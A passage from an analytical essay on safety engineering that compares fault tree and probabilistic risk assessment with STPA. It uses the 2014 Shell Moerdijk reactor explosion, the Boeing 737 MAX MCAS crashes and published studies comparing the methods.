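Five years after her thesis, Marais co-wrote a review that treats the two traditions as complementary. In *Highlights from the literature on accident causation and system safety* (2010), Saleh, Marais and colleagues fault sociological theories of accidents for neglecting technical causes and credit PRA with supplying part of what is missing. They also say the idea of safety as a control problem is becoming fundamental to the field.

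## Accidents in which the equipment worked as designed: Shell Moerdijk and the Boeing 737 MAX

Marais and Paté-Cornell mostly criticize analysts for leaving out causes they knew about. PRA faces a harder test when nobody at the company believes the cause exists. Risk analysts say that a tree can include design errors and functional failures as well as broken parts. An explosion at a Dutch chemical plant shows how strong that reply is.

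### The explosion at Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014 two explosions destroyed a unit at Shell's Moerdijk plant, injured two contractors and threw debris up to 800 metres. According to the Dutch Safety Board's report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2015), operators were restarting two reactors after a maintenance stop. Workers had just replaced the catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up the chemical reaction.

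Before production could begin, the operators had to warm the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The liquid trickles down over the pellets and coats them in a thin film, and a flow of nitrogen helps to spread it. The designers had calculated a nitrogen flow of 475 kilograms an hour. That evening it was about 240, and Shell calculated after the accident that it should have been about 1,700. The flow of ethylbenzene into the second reactor also dropped almost to zero twice in the last hour, so parts of the pellet bed stayed dry.

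At about 90 °C the ethylbenzene began to react with a chromium compound in the catalyst and gave off heat. Liquid carried the heat away from the pellets it covered, but the dry patches grew hotter, and the reactors' few temperature sensors did not detect them. Eventually the ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide in the catalyst and produced gas.

The gas would normally have left through an outlet to a flare. At 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic safeguard closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. Nobody reopened it. The operators had twice added heat by hand because they thought the reactors were warming too slowly, but the first reactor warmed from 20 to 130 °C in two hours, nearly twice the rate in the design documents. An alarm for high pressure in the gas system sounded 23 seconds before the second reactor burst.

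Leveson uses the accident as a main example in her 2026 paper. She points out that the level protection and relief valves worked as designed. Engineers had configured the control software for normal production, so it gave the operators little help during a start-up and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure rose.

The operators saw alarms and unsteady readings all evening but took them as normal, because levels and flows had also been hard to stabilise in earlier start-ups. The panel operator and the team leader had never restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which happens once every three or four years. The Board thinks they should have stopped, but adds that Shell had left them unable to foresee the consequences of their decisions. A Dutch court later fined the company for taking too few precautions (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019).

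### The same events in a fault tree

The top event is "a reactor bursts". It requires both a runaway reaction (one that speeds up from its own heat) and gas that cannot escape fast enough, so these two go under an AND gate. In a simplified tree, each has three causes, also joined by AND.

| Branch | Basic event | What Shell knew or believed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway reaction | R: ethylbenzene reacts with the catalyst | A test in 1977, with a different catalyst, had found no reaction |
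| Runaway reaction | D: part of the catalyst bed stays dry | A known danger in production, but nobody had considered it for warming up |
| Runaway reaction | H: operators keep heating | Alarms and unsteady levels were familiar |
| Trapped gas | L: the level protection closes the gas outlet | Intended, to keep liquid out of the flare |
| Trapped gas | N: nobody reopens the outlet | Shell relied on experienced operators to manage a start-up |
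| Trapped gas | V: the relief valves are too small for a runaway | The designers thought a runaway was impossible in production |

The tree has one minimal cut set, {R, D, H, L, N, V}, and none of the six events is a broken component. R is a fact about chemistry, V is a design decision, and L is a protective device working as designed but at the wrong time, which would count as a command fault under the 1981 handbook. The analysts are right that a fault tree can represent all of these events.

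Putting numbers on the tree is more awkward. Suppose an analyst gives each event a probability of 0.1 and multiplies them as if they were independent. The result is one explosion in a million start-ups, and many analysts would drop a scenario that rare. But R and V do not vary from one start-up to the next. Once Shell had loaded this catalyst into a unit with these relief valves, both were certain. D was probably close to certain too, since even the designers' nitrogen flow was less than a third of what the pellets needed. That leaves the level protection, the heating and the closed outlet. If the level protection trips in one start-up in ten, operators carry on through familiar alarms 80 per cent of the time, and nobody reopens the outlet half of the time, the probability is:

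0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, or one start-up in 25

(These figures are invented. Only the difference between them and one in a million matters.)

A probability for R is therefore a measure of the analyst's doubt. If an analyst had been 99.9 per cent sure that the two substances did not react, the calculation would have given 0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004, although the true figure for this plant was either 0.04 or zero. A laboratory test, which the Board calls basic, would have settled which. This supports Leveson's comment on the miswired relief valve, that anyone who suspects a design error should investigate it rather than quantify it. Still, a calculation can be a good argument for the test, because even a slight doubt about R is serious when an accident could destroy a reactor and kill the people beside it.

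### Three studies that missed the reaction

The tree above shows that analysts could have represented the Moerdijk explosion in a model once somebody had thought of its cause. It does not show that they would have discovered the cause, by thinking of it or by testing, before it did harm. Shell's own safety studies offer some evidence about whether they would have.

The Dutch Safety Board describes three safety studies at Shell Moerdijk. A 1997 design review examined how the unit could fail during production and during a preparatory step called reduction, but not during the warming before reduction, because Shell regarded ethylbenzene as inert. A safety report that Dutch law required from 2000 contained ten accident scenarios for the plant, none of them a reactor vessel explosion. In 2010 and 2011 Shell carried out a Reactive Hazard Assessment, a study meant to find dangerous chemical reactions.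 Its method was derived from one that the US Environmental Protection Agency used for environmental effects. Because the method did not account for conditions inside a reactor and did not suit complex substances such as catalysts, the analysts filled the gap with assumptions.

Information about the hazard was available. The safety data sheet for ethylbenzene warned of violent reactions with strong oxidisers, and a standard handbook described how many hydrocarbons react with chromium(VI) oxide, which the catalyst contained. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its production process, and the share of chromium(VI) compounds in the catalyst rose from 0.1–0.2 per cent to as much as 5 per cent. The new data sheet gave the figure, but the manufacturer did not draw attention to it because the product still met the agreed specification. When Shell screened the new catalyst for risks in 2014, its staff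 assumed that the properties had not changed.

Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell, later explained in a talk that the company's experiments had not covered the reaction because their planners considered the liquid inert, according to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society. One lesson she drew was that development teams should let outsiders review their test programmes.

None of the three studies was a PRA, so they do not prove that a PRA would have missed the reaction. But PRA analysts would have asked the same chemists and received the same answer. Setting R to zero makes the cut set's probability zero, and in practice the analysts would not have drawn the branch.

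The studies don't fit Leveson's diagnosis neatly either. She blames methods that look for component failures, but the 2010–11 assessment was meant to look for chemical reactions. It missed this one because of a belief about chemistry that dated from 1977 and because its method could not handle a catalyst.

### What a count of earlier runaways could have told Shell

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, use the problem of undiscovered causes to argue mathematically against relying on PRA. Their example is the South Texas nuclear plant, where three of a reactor's 57 control rods stopped slightly short of the bottom during an unexpected shutdown in December 1995. The rods had passed their test before the reactor returned to full power. Engineers later found that fuel assemblies already exposed to radiation were becoming prone to buckling, which nobody had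 known to be a problem in that type of reactor. The rods still worked because the designers had allowed a margin.

In Wortman and Kee's notation, X is 1 if the plant's protections work at time t and 0 if they don't, and F is everything engineers know at that time. An analyst would like to know P(X = 0), but can only calculate P(X = 0 | F), the probability given that knowledge. The two are certain to be equal only if engineers have discovered every way the protections can fail, and nobody can ever be sure that they have. Wortman and Kee conclude that regulators should keep requiring safety margins and several layers of defence.

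The argument is sound up to a point, and it applies equally to STPA, whose users cannot list a cause that nobody has thought of. But Wortman and Kee overstate it when they write that quantitative analysis always gives optimistic results. Analysts can also overestimate the causes they do know, as most did at Halden when they assumed that a crew's first failure would make a second more likely. Margins can also be omitted by mistake. At Moerdijk the designers left out relief valves that could cope with a runaway because they believed that one could not happen. The same belief removed both the basic event from the analysis and the margin that would have protected the plant despite that omission.

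Analysts can also estimate the frequency of an event without knowing its mechanism, by counting past occurrences. Shell had told Dutch inspectors in 1997 and 1998 that a runaway in these reactors was impossible. One happened in 1999, a month after the plant first started, when too much hydrogen entered too quickly. Shell added temperature protections but did not revisit its claim. In April 2010 a reactor at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, ran away during warming and reached more than 685 °C (the design temperature at Moerdijk was 210 °C). It did not explode, partly because the gas outlet was opened in time. The Nanhai operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not examine that suggestion.

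Suppose that Shell's plants of this kind had run for a total of 40 plant-years by 2011. Two runaways in that time would be one every 20 plant-years, whatever the cause. An analyst who knew that rate but no chemistry would have had good reason to ask whether the relief valves could cope. Vesely and colleagues recommend checking PRAs against precursors, events that could have led to an accident, because precursors are common enough to give meaningful statistics. In this case, analysts using the statistical approach that Leveson distrusts would have asked the right question sooner than analysts relying on a theory of the reaction.

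### Whether STPA would have found it

An STPA analyst at Moerdijk would have taken "pressure in the reactor above its limit" as a hazard and gone through the commands one by one. Two obvious unsafe control actions are "the level protection closes the gas outlet while the reactor is producing gas" and "the operator adds heat when part of the bed is already too hot". The analyst could write down both without knowing what would produce the gas. STPA has a real advantage here over fault tree analysis. A fault tree analyst might also reach the closed outlet, by asking what could stop gas from leaving, but would be more tempted to stop at "outlet valve jams", since failure data exist for jammed valves.

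The advantage is smaller for the reaction itself. Leveson writes that everyone involved believed ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. A team with that belief would have expected no gas, and could easily have accepted the closed outlet as harmless during warming. In the last step of STPA, the analyst asks what false beliefs could lead a controller to act unsafely, and a persistent analyst might have asked how Shell knew that ethylbenzene was inert. The analysis would then have found the hazard only if someone looked up the answer and noticed that it dated from 1977 and concerned a different catalyst.

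Leveson proposes recording such assumptions during the hazard analysis and monitoring them, so that a change in the catalyst would trigger a check. This seems a good idea, because it is easier to get engineers to write "ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst" as an assumption than to write the opposite as a basic event. However, Shell already had a procedure for assessing changes before making them, and the company either skipped it or, as with the catalyst in 2014, carried out a screening that repeated the old assumption.

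Leveson's detailed study, *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, cannot settle the matter. She wrote it for a European benchmarking exercise in 2016–17, using CAST, the accident-investigation counterpart of STPA. She took the facts, including the reaction, from the Board's report, and says in a footnote that she knows very little about chemical engineering. She also warns at length against hindsight bias, a warning that applies equally to claims that either method would have prevented the explosion.

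IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes more simply that designers should base their safeguards on measured data about reaction hazards. The easiest way to discover R was to heat some of the new pellets in ethylbenzene, and an analyst using either method could have recommended that test.

### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX case differs because Boeing had the dangerous event on its list. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and either of two sensors reported too high an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement and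 the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing 157. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one. MCAS responded as its designers had specified. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control.

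*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), examines how Boeing assessed this danger. It relies on the preliminary accident reports. Boeing carried out a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function could go wrong and grade the severity of each. The grade determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In March 2016 it revised MCAS, repeated the assessment in a simulator and kept the grade.

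The grade depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. It assumed that they would readily recognise the movement of the stabilizer, pull the nose back up without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. These were Boeing's standard assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed them.

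Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded to the fault, but its engineers produced the fault by moving the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, because they wanted to study the pilots' response whatever the cause. In flight, the false reading also set off a stick shaker (a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall) and warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety report that the NTSB reviewed covered these effects.

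The omission resembles the shared power supply in the two-pump example. The false reading belongs in two places in the tree, under "MCAS pushes the nose down" and under "the pilots do not respond in time". Let S be the false reading and K the pilots' failure to respond. The probability of a crash from this cause is:

P(S) × P(K | S)

Boeing's simulator tests examined how pilots responded to a moving stabilizer with no other alarms. Suppose S happens once in 100,000 flights, one crew in 1,000 fails when the cockpit is otherwise quiet, and half of all crews fail when other alarms are sounding. The estimated crash rate is then one in 100 million flights if the analysis assumes a quiet cockpit, but one in 200,000, or 500 times as high, if it uses the real conditions.

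These numbers are again invented, and the accident record contains little data to replace them. The false reading occurred on three flights that the NTSB discusses, and two of them crashed. On the other, the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, the crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. But investigators looked at these flights because of the crashes, so two in three isn't a fair estimate of how often crews fail.

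### Wrong inputs or the wrong method

A defender of PRA can say that the method was sound and Boeing put a bad number into it. Vesely and colleagues made the general argument in 2002, writing that using a model with invalid assumptions "is not the fault of the PRA or model". The 1981 handbook's rule for dependent events would have corrected the error. The crashes also began with a false reading from a single sensor, the kind of event a component-focused method should handle well. The NTSB asked that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce and that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots, but it did not ask the FAA to abandon safety assessments.

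Leveson's side can answer that the process encouraged the mistake. It assessed the hazard, a movement of the stabilizer, separately from its cause, a false reading, and so left out the other effects the false reading would have in the cockpit. It also based the depth of later analysis on a severity grade that relied on an untested assumption about how pilots would respond. Once Boeing had decided that pilots would cope, it had less reason under the rules to examine whether they would. A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that manufacturers had no methods for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and the NTSB found that better tools were still neither common nor required in 2019.

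The first argument is better as a judgement on fault trees, because the tree needs only one more branch and a conditional probability, but Leveson's side has the stronger case about how regulators and manufacturers certify aircraft. An input that the regulator's guidance permits and the manufacturer uses on every model is part of the method in practice, so calling it a mistake in one application understates the problem.

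STPA would probably have helped more with the 737 MAX than at Moerdijk. "MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal" is an unsafe control action, and a wrong sensor reading is the first cause an analyst would think of. The analyst would then ask what feedback the pilots receive as controllers, which leads to the alarms. STPA has no severity grade that assumes good piloting, so nobody could have set the scenario aside so early. This is an inference from the method's instructions, though, and a hurried team could have written "pilots follow the runaway stabilizer procedure" in an STPA too.

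### Whether software can have a failure probability

MCAS also illustrates the dispute over software. Leveson writes that software "does not 'fail' unless the underlying computer hardware fails", so in her view there are no software failures to assign a probability to. MCAS fits her account well because the program followed its specification on both flights.

It doesn't follow that no probability exists. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is either safe or unsafe in each situation, but the situations arrive irregularly. Let s be a situation and let u(s) be 1 if the program's behaviour in it is unsafe and 0 if not. The probability of unsafe behaviour on a given occasion is:

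Σ P(s) × u(s), summed over every situation s

All the randomness comes from the operating conditions, which P(s) describes, while u(s) is a fixed property of the program and the plant around it.

In the batch reactor from Leveson's 2004 paper, for example, the software froze the controls after any alarm, which was dangerous only just after someone had added catalyst. Suppose the plant runs 200 batches a year, the dangerous period lasts 15 minutes in each, and alarms come at random, on average once every 1,000 hours. The plant spends 50 hours a year in the dangerous state, so the software does harm 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. If the company switches to smaller batches and runs 800 a year, the same software does harm once in five years.

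A "software failure rate" is therefore a rate for a program in particular operating conditions. Moving the program to another plant, or using the same plant differently, can change the rate by any amount. Redundancy doesn't help much, because two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will behave unsafely in the same situations, so their beta factor is 1.

Leveson's better objection is about what the analyst knows. An analyst who can list the situations in which u(s) is 1 should normally have the program corrected, which makes the rate unnecessary. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the whole sum by running the program in a sample of situations and counting those in which u(s) is 1. This is legitimate if the sample matches real use, but showing that a rate is very low takes an enormous number of runs, and the sample may miss rare situations.

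At Moerdijk, warming up after a catalyst change might take six hours every three and a half years, about 0.02 per cent of the time. Records of the control software's performance would therefore have come almost entirely from normal production, for which engineers had designed the software. An analyst could have used them to calculate an excellent reliability figure that was accurate for nearly every hour of the plant's life. But the plant was starting up on the evening of 3 June 2014, and the analyst would have needed a separate estimate for start-ups, of which there had been only a handful.

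In a fault tree, a box labelled "Software fails" with a single number is poor practice, because it hides the situations the number depends on. A box labelled "alarm within 15 minutes of adding catalyst" is much better, because the plant can measure how often that happens and readers can see what to change.

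## The same system analysed both ways

Nobody applied STPA to the Moerdijk reactors or to MCAS before the accidents, so any claim about what it would have found is an inference. Some researchers have compared the methods more directly by analysing the same system with both STPA and an older method. In an ideal comparison, equally skilled teams would get the same documents, nobody involved would know beforehand which hazards were real, and the system's later history would show which predictions were correct. Most published comparisons fall well short of this.

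### Worked examples, redone

The 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* uses a pressure tank to teach fault tree analysis. A pump fills the tank, a pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the switch does not. The reader has to work out how the tank could rupture. Leveson redrew the tree in *Safeware* in 1995, two other authors did so in a 1999 textbook, and Ladkin's group at Bielefeld produced its own version in 2000.

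In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) judged his group's fault tree clearly more complete than the others. But he was assessing his own group's work, and later authors could build on earlier trees. His group analysed the causes at work in the tank's control loops, then converted the result into a fault tree by fixed rules. STPA users also search control loops, but Ladkin's group did so four years before Leveson's 2004 paper on STAMP, and produced an ordinary fault tree.

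ARP 4761 is the aerospace industry's guidance on safety assessment, and its main worked example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. In 2014 Leveson and four colleagues analysed the same brakes with STPA. They reported hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

*A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Squair, 2014), the message Ladkin was answering, pointed out that Leveson's team had compared STPA with a textbook illustration. Other engineers had published problems with that illustration in 1999, and Squair did not think it served the standard well. But he agreed with the team that the standard concentrates on failure. It tells engineers to identify "each failure condition" and then ask how failures could cause the hazards. An engineer who follows it literally has little reason to list cases where software does what its specification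 requires at a dangerous moment.

The team was fairly modest about its own result. It called STPA "one possibility" and wanted engineers to explore other approaches too.

The third example, the in-trail procedure, was a real proposal to let aircraft over the ocean change altitude where the usual separation rules would stop them. Fleming and colleagues, who included Leveson, applied STPA to it in 2013 and compared the results with the official safety analysis. They identified 19 safety requirements that appeared in neither of the two official documents, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017).

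Thomas (2012), who worked at MIT, gives an example of such an omission in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, which reproduces part of a fault tree for what appears to be the same procedure. The tree gives three causes for air traffic control failing to notice that one aircraft is closing on another too fast: the controller checks the speed difference incorrectly, the crew reports the wrong relative position, or the transmission corrupts the message. It leaves out the possibility that the controller doesn't check at all.

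Suppose each of the three listed causes has a probability of 0.0001 and controllers skip the check one time in a thousand. The tree gives 0.0003, while the true figure is 0.0013, more than four times as high. An analyst can add the missing cause as one more input to an OR gate. But an STPA analyst looks first for required actions that are not taken, whereas the rules for fault trees mostly cover how to combine causes that somebody has already thought of. Thomas concludes that nobody can verify that a fault tree is complete.

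He also acknowledged that STPA's users had so far worked without rigorous procedures. He proposed checking each command in every combination of the conditions that matter to it. For a train door, these might be whether the train is moving, whether it is lined up with the platform and whether there is an emergency. In each of the eight combinations, the analyst asks whether opening the door is dangerous and whether leaving it shut is, which makes 16 questions. The search is then complete for those three conditions, but not for a condition that nobody put in the model, such as a reactive catalyst at Moerdijk.

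### Ladkin's case for adding checks

Ladkin accepted that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. He said a common response to such papers is that any doctoral student can improve a technique until it does better on one chosen example. He also thought people too rarely drew the other obvious conclusion, that the traditional method probably does miss things if a great many papers each show it missing something.

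Both points seem right. Many reworked examples together are good evidence that engineers need something better than the old methods, but poor evidence that they need any particular replacement. Ladkin's own illustration involves STPA. In 2010 Daniel Jackson took an example from Leveson's new book, analysed it with a formal modelling language called Alloy, and found things that the STPA analysis had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then began a third kind of analysis and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. If a successful rework were enough reason to abandon a method, engineers would have had to abandon STPA too.

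Ladkin criticises current practice nearly as harshly as Leveson does. He wrote that the techniques named in aviation rules, as engineers commonly apply them, miss hazards that somebody needs to find. In one of his cases, an error in start-up software made a Boeing 777 pitch without any command after it left Perth in 2005. In another, near Learmonth, Western Australia, in 2008, an Airbus A330's flight control computer accepted intermittent false readings from a faulty unit, and the aircraft pitched violently enough to injure people on board. He complained that engineers follow the guidance, fix whatever it shows them, and treat anything else as nonexistent or somebody else's concern.

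Ladkin disagreed with Leveson about the remedy. Fault tree analysis and the other traditional techniques lack a reliable test of whether their results are complete. He wanted engineers to devise such a test and add it to those techniques, and expected this to help a great deal without making them learn "an entire sociological-system model". He also doubted that any method could explain some human errors. In the 2013 Asiana crash at San Francisco, he wrote, nothing was wrong with the aircraft, yet an experienced crew did not monitor the basics of the approach until it was too late, and he put the chance of a method explaining why at about zero.

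This is a reasonable middle position, but Ladkin doesn't show that added checks would be enough. His best example of an improved fault tree is the pressure tank, where the improvement came from analysing control loops. An engineer who adds this analysis to a fault tree is already doing a good part of what Leveson recommends.

### Twenty-one students in Stuttgart

A controlled experiment avoids some of the problems with reworked examples, because the experimenter decides who uses which method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and with FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), in which engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects. They ran the experiment at the University of Stuttgart, which Ladkin had found to be the only German university that taught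 fault trees to a usable standard. However, just three of the 21 participants reported knowing fault trees from their studies.

The students worked in three groups of seven, writing safety requirements for the software in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system, so the result could not be due to an unusually good group or an unusually easy system. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it.

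| Method | Share of all requirements written | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23 per cent | 40 per cent | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33 per cent | 63 per cent | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44 per cent | 70 per cent | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first column were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA the less efficient method because it took longer, but students using it also wrote more requirements: about 45 per cent more per minute than with fault trees and 10 per cent more than with FMEA. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

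Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of the real hazards that somebody finds. Here it means each group's share of all the requirements the groups wrote. The three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent, which would not happen if the groups had often found the same requirement and the experimenters had counted it once. The figure therefore seems to measure how many requirements each group wrote, and it gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that would prevent a crash.

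Other choices favoured STPA. Fault tree analysis starts from a single unwanted event and isn't designed to produce a list of software requirements, whereas STPA naturally leads to one. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by using Leveson's classification of control flaws, and took the train doors partly from a paper by Leveson and Thomas. They have also developed an STPA-based method for software with Leveson. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners with two hours' training write more software requirements using STPA, but it provides little evidence about experts or about which list would prevent more accidents.

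### Collision avoidance in a car

Sulaman and colleagues had no part in developing STPA, and noted that its developers had carried out many of the earlier comparisons. The system they analysed warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sardar Sulaman had applied STPA to it in 2014. For the new study, Armin Beer, a consultant with 20 years' experience in industry, applied FMEA to the system using the same documents, without looking at the STPA results. They roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

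Sulaman had listed 22 hazards and Beer listed 21. Two of Sulaman's hazards each matched two of Beer's, so merging the lists gives 30 hazards, of which 11 appear on both, 11 only on the STPA list and 8 only on the FMEA list. (The article's text gives 9 for STPA alone, but its table shows 11.)

Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve the car braking unnecessarily. An analyst who asks what happens if a component stops working can easily overlook these hazards, because the brakes work. Sulaman also recorded causes in more detail, such as signals that arrive late or corrupted.

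But STPA missed some important hazards too, including a failure to hand control back to the driver's own brake and an attacker imitating one of the sensors. FMEA users score each entry from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. The braking failure scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, and no entry on Beer's list scored higher. STPA's developers had claimed that traditional methods miss software hazards, but Beer and Sulaman found them in similar proportions. Neither found any hazards involving human error, perhaps because the driver has so little to do.

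Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results and complemented each other. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both missed. After merging, Beer's list has 19 hazards, and Sulaman had found 11 of them, or 58 per cent. If Sulaman found the same share of all the hazards in the system, the total would be:

22 × 19 / 11 = 38

That leaves 8 hazards on neither list. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The estimate assumes that the analysts found hazards independently and that all hazards were equally easy to find. Since some are obvious to everybody, the true number is probably higher than 38. This is a crude completeness check of the kind Ladkin wanted, and any company that can afford two independent analysts could use it.

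An obvious weakness of the study is that only one person applied each method. The American study of control-room crews showed how far two teams can diverge even when they use the same method, so some of the difference between the lists may come from Sulaman and Beer rather than from the methods. Sulaman also did the first matching of the two lists, though Beer reviewed it.

### A fertilizer plant and a hydrogen fire

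For evidence of how the methods perform in industry, which students and small examples can't provide, Leveson relies on a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues. She calls it the most scientific and useful comparison with HAZOP. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature deviated from the design. Leveson calls HAZOP very powerful because it covers deviations as well as failures.

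According to Leveson, an experienced HAZOP team studied a fertilizer plant's system for removing carbon dioxide before the plant opened. The study produced 436 actions, mostly concerning alarms, interlocks, procedures and conditions such as "no flow", and independent reviewers checked the results. None of the actions addressed the need to close a valve supplying seal gas when the methanator, a reactor further along the process, tripped. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running.

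A team of qualified STPA analysts later studied the same system. They did not know about the fire and received only information from before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Even so, it identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the company eventually took. It also found conflicts between controllers, such as an automatic trip that coincides with an operator's command to open a valve.

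This result is impressive and comes from a real accident, but it is much weaker evidence about which method is better, because the study began with a flaw that HAZOP had missed. Suppose HAZOP and STPA teams each catch 90 per cent of design flaws, independently of each other. An STPA team will then catch nine out of ten flaws that a HAZOP team missed, so a study of one such flaw will probably favour STPA even though neither method is better. A fair test would also include plants where an accident followed an STPA and a HAZOP team was brought in afterwards.

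The comparison also has smaller problems. The STPA team could ask people about the system who may have known about the fire. Leveson says their answers drew only on earlier material, but an analyst can still infer from a prompt answer that a question is a good one. She does not report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it's hard to know whether the valve stood out or was one item in another list of several hundred. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her, also appears to have co-written the study.

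The study does support the narrower conclusion that a company can still learn something important from an STPA after a careful HAZOP, with less than half the effort the HAZOP took.

### Do all evaluations favour STPA?

In her 2024 slides, Leveson claimed that all evaluations had favoured STPA. Two years later she wrote that "very few scientific comparisons" with HAZOP had been made, that the published ones had methodological weaknesses, and that more were needed. The later statement concerns only HAZOP, so it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, but it makes the earlier claim sound much less impressive.

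The claim that STPA comes out ahead every time also seems to be false. Sulaman and colleagues reported a draw in 2017. In 2026 Leveson complained that published comparisons often set an expert HAZOP team against STPA users who were new to the method and applied it badly. Her complaint is fair, but it suggests that STPA did not come out ahead in some of those comparisons.

The favourable results mostly come from people close to STPA. Leveson worked on the wheel brake and the in-trail procedure. She and Thomas also co-wrote a 2014 study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft. Sulaman and colleagues report that in this study STPA identified every cause in the fault trees used to certify the craft, plus others. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have collaborated with Leveson, and Thomas apparently contributed to the fertilizer study. Developers often know a method best, so this doesn't discredit their findings.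 But the most independent of these comparisons ended in a draw, and it involved only two analysts.

The evidence on cost and time is just as unsettled. Leveson writes that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper, especially once analysts had experience with it. The Stuttgart students took about a third longer with STPA than with fault trees, Sulaman and Beer took about the same time, and the team at the fertilizer plant took less than half the time.

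Together, the comparisons are good evidence that STPA users find causes that other analysts miss, especially absent commands, unwanted commands and unsafely designed automation. They don't show that an STPA makes the older analysis unnecessary. Leveson has moved some way towards this view, and her position is now similar to Ladkin's on this point. She ends her 2026 paper by saying that the process industry must upgrade its tools "even if the answer is not STAMP".

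### STPA findings inside fault trees

The American nuclear industry has tried to use both methods. Plants are replacing old analogue controls with digital ones, and their owners need to know how the new software affects the results of a PRA. The Electric Power Research Institute developed HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems) for this purpose. Analysts first apply STPA to the digital controls. They then enter the unsafe control actions it identifies as events in a fault tree, and use the tree to judge how much each one matters to the plant and how strongly engineers must guard against it.

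The plant with two pumps shows what the tree contributes. Suppose a single program now controls both pumps, and an STPA identifies two unsafe control actions. In X, the program does not start pump A, though pump B is unaffected. In Y, it stops both pumps while the vessel is hot. Nobody knows the probability of either. The analyst can still assume that each one has happened and see what the tree gives for the loss of emergency cooling, which was 0.000151 with shared causes included:

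- If X has happened, cooling depends on pump B and the power supply, so the probability is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011.
- If Y has happened, the plant has lost its cooling, so the probability is 1.

If the owner wants the total to stay below 0.0002, there is room for another 0.000049. X alone would use up that margin if it happened about once in every 20 times the plant needed cooling, and Y would if it happened about once in every 20,000. Engineers must therefore hold Y to a limit about a thousand times stricter than the limit for X. An STPA alone would list both as unsafe control actions without giving this ratio, and a fault tree alone would probably contain neither.

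RESHA (Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis), from Idaho National Laboratory, builds on the same idea but focuses on common-cause failure. Reactor protection systems have several redundant channels, which often run the same software. Analysts draw a fault tree of the hardware, use STPA to find unsafe control actions at each level of redundancy, and add these actions to the tree beside the hardware failures. Where the same unsafe action could occur in every channel, they add a shared event.

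The shared event matters because identical programs given identical readings fail together, which means their beta factor is 1. Suppose each pump had its own controller running the same software, and each controller wrongly left its pump off once in a thousand times. An analyst who entered the two errors as separate events would calculate the chance of both pumps staying off as one in a million, when it is really one in a thousand.

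In both HAZCADS and RESHA, defenders of PRA concede that analysts drawing fault trees can't be relied on to think of events like X and Y, at least for software. They also concede that the industry therefore needs a separate search for these events, and that Leveson's control loops are a better place to look.

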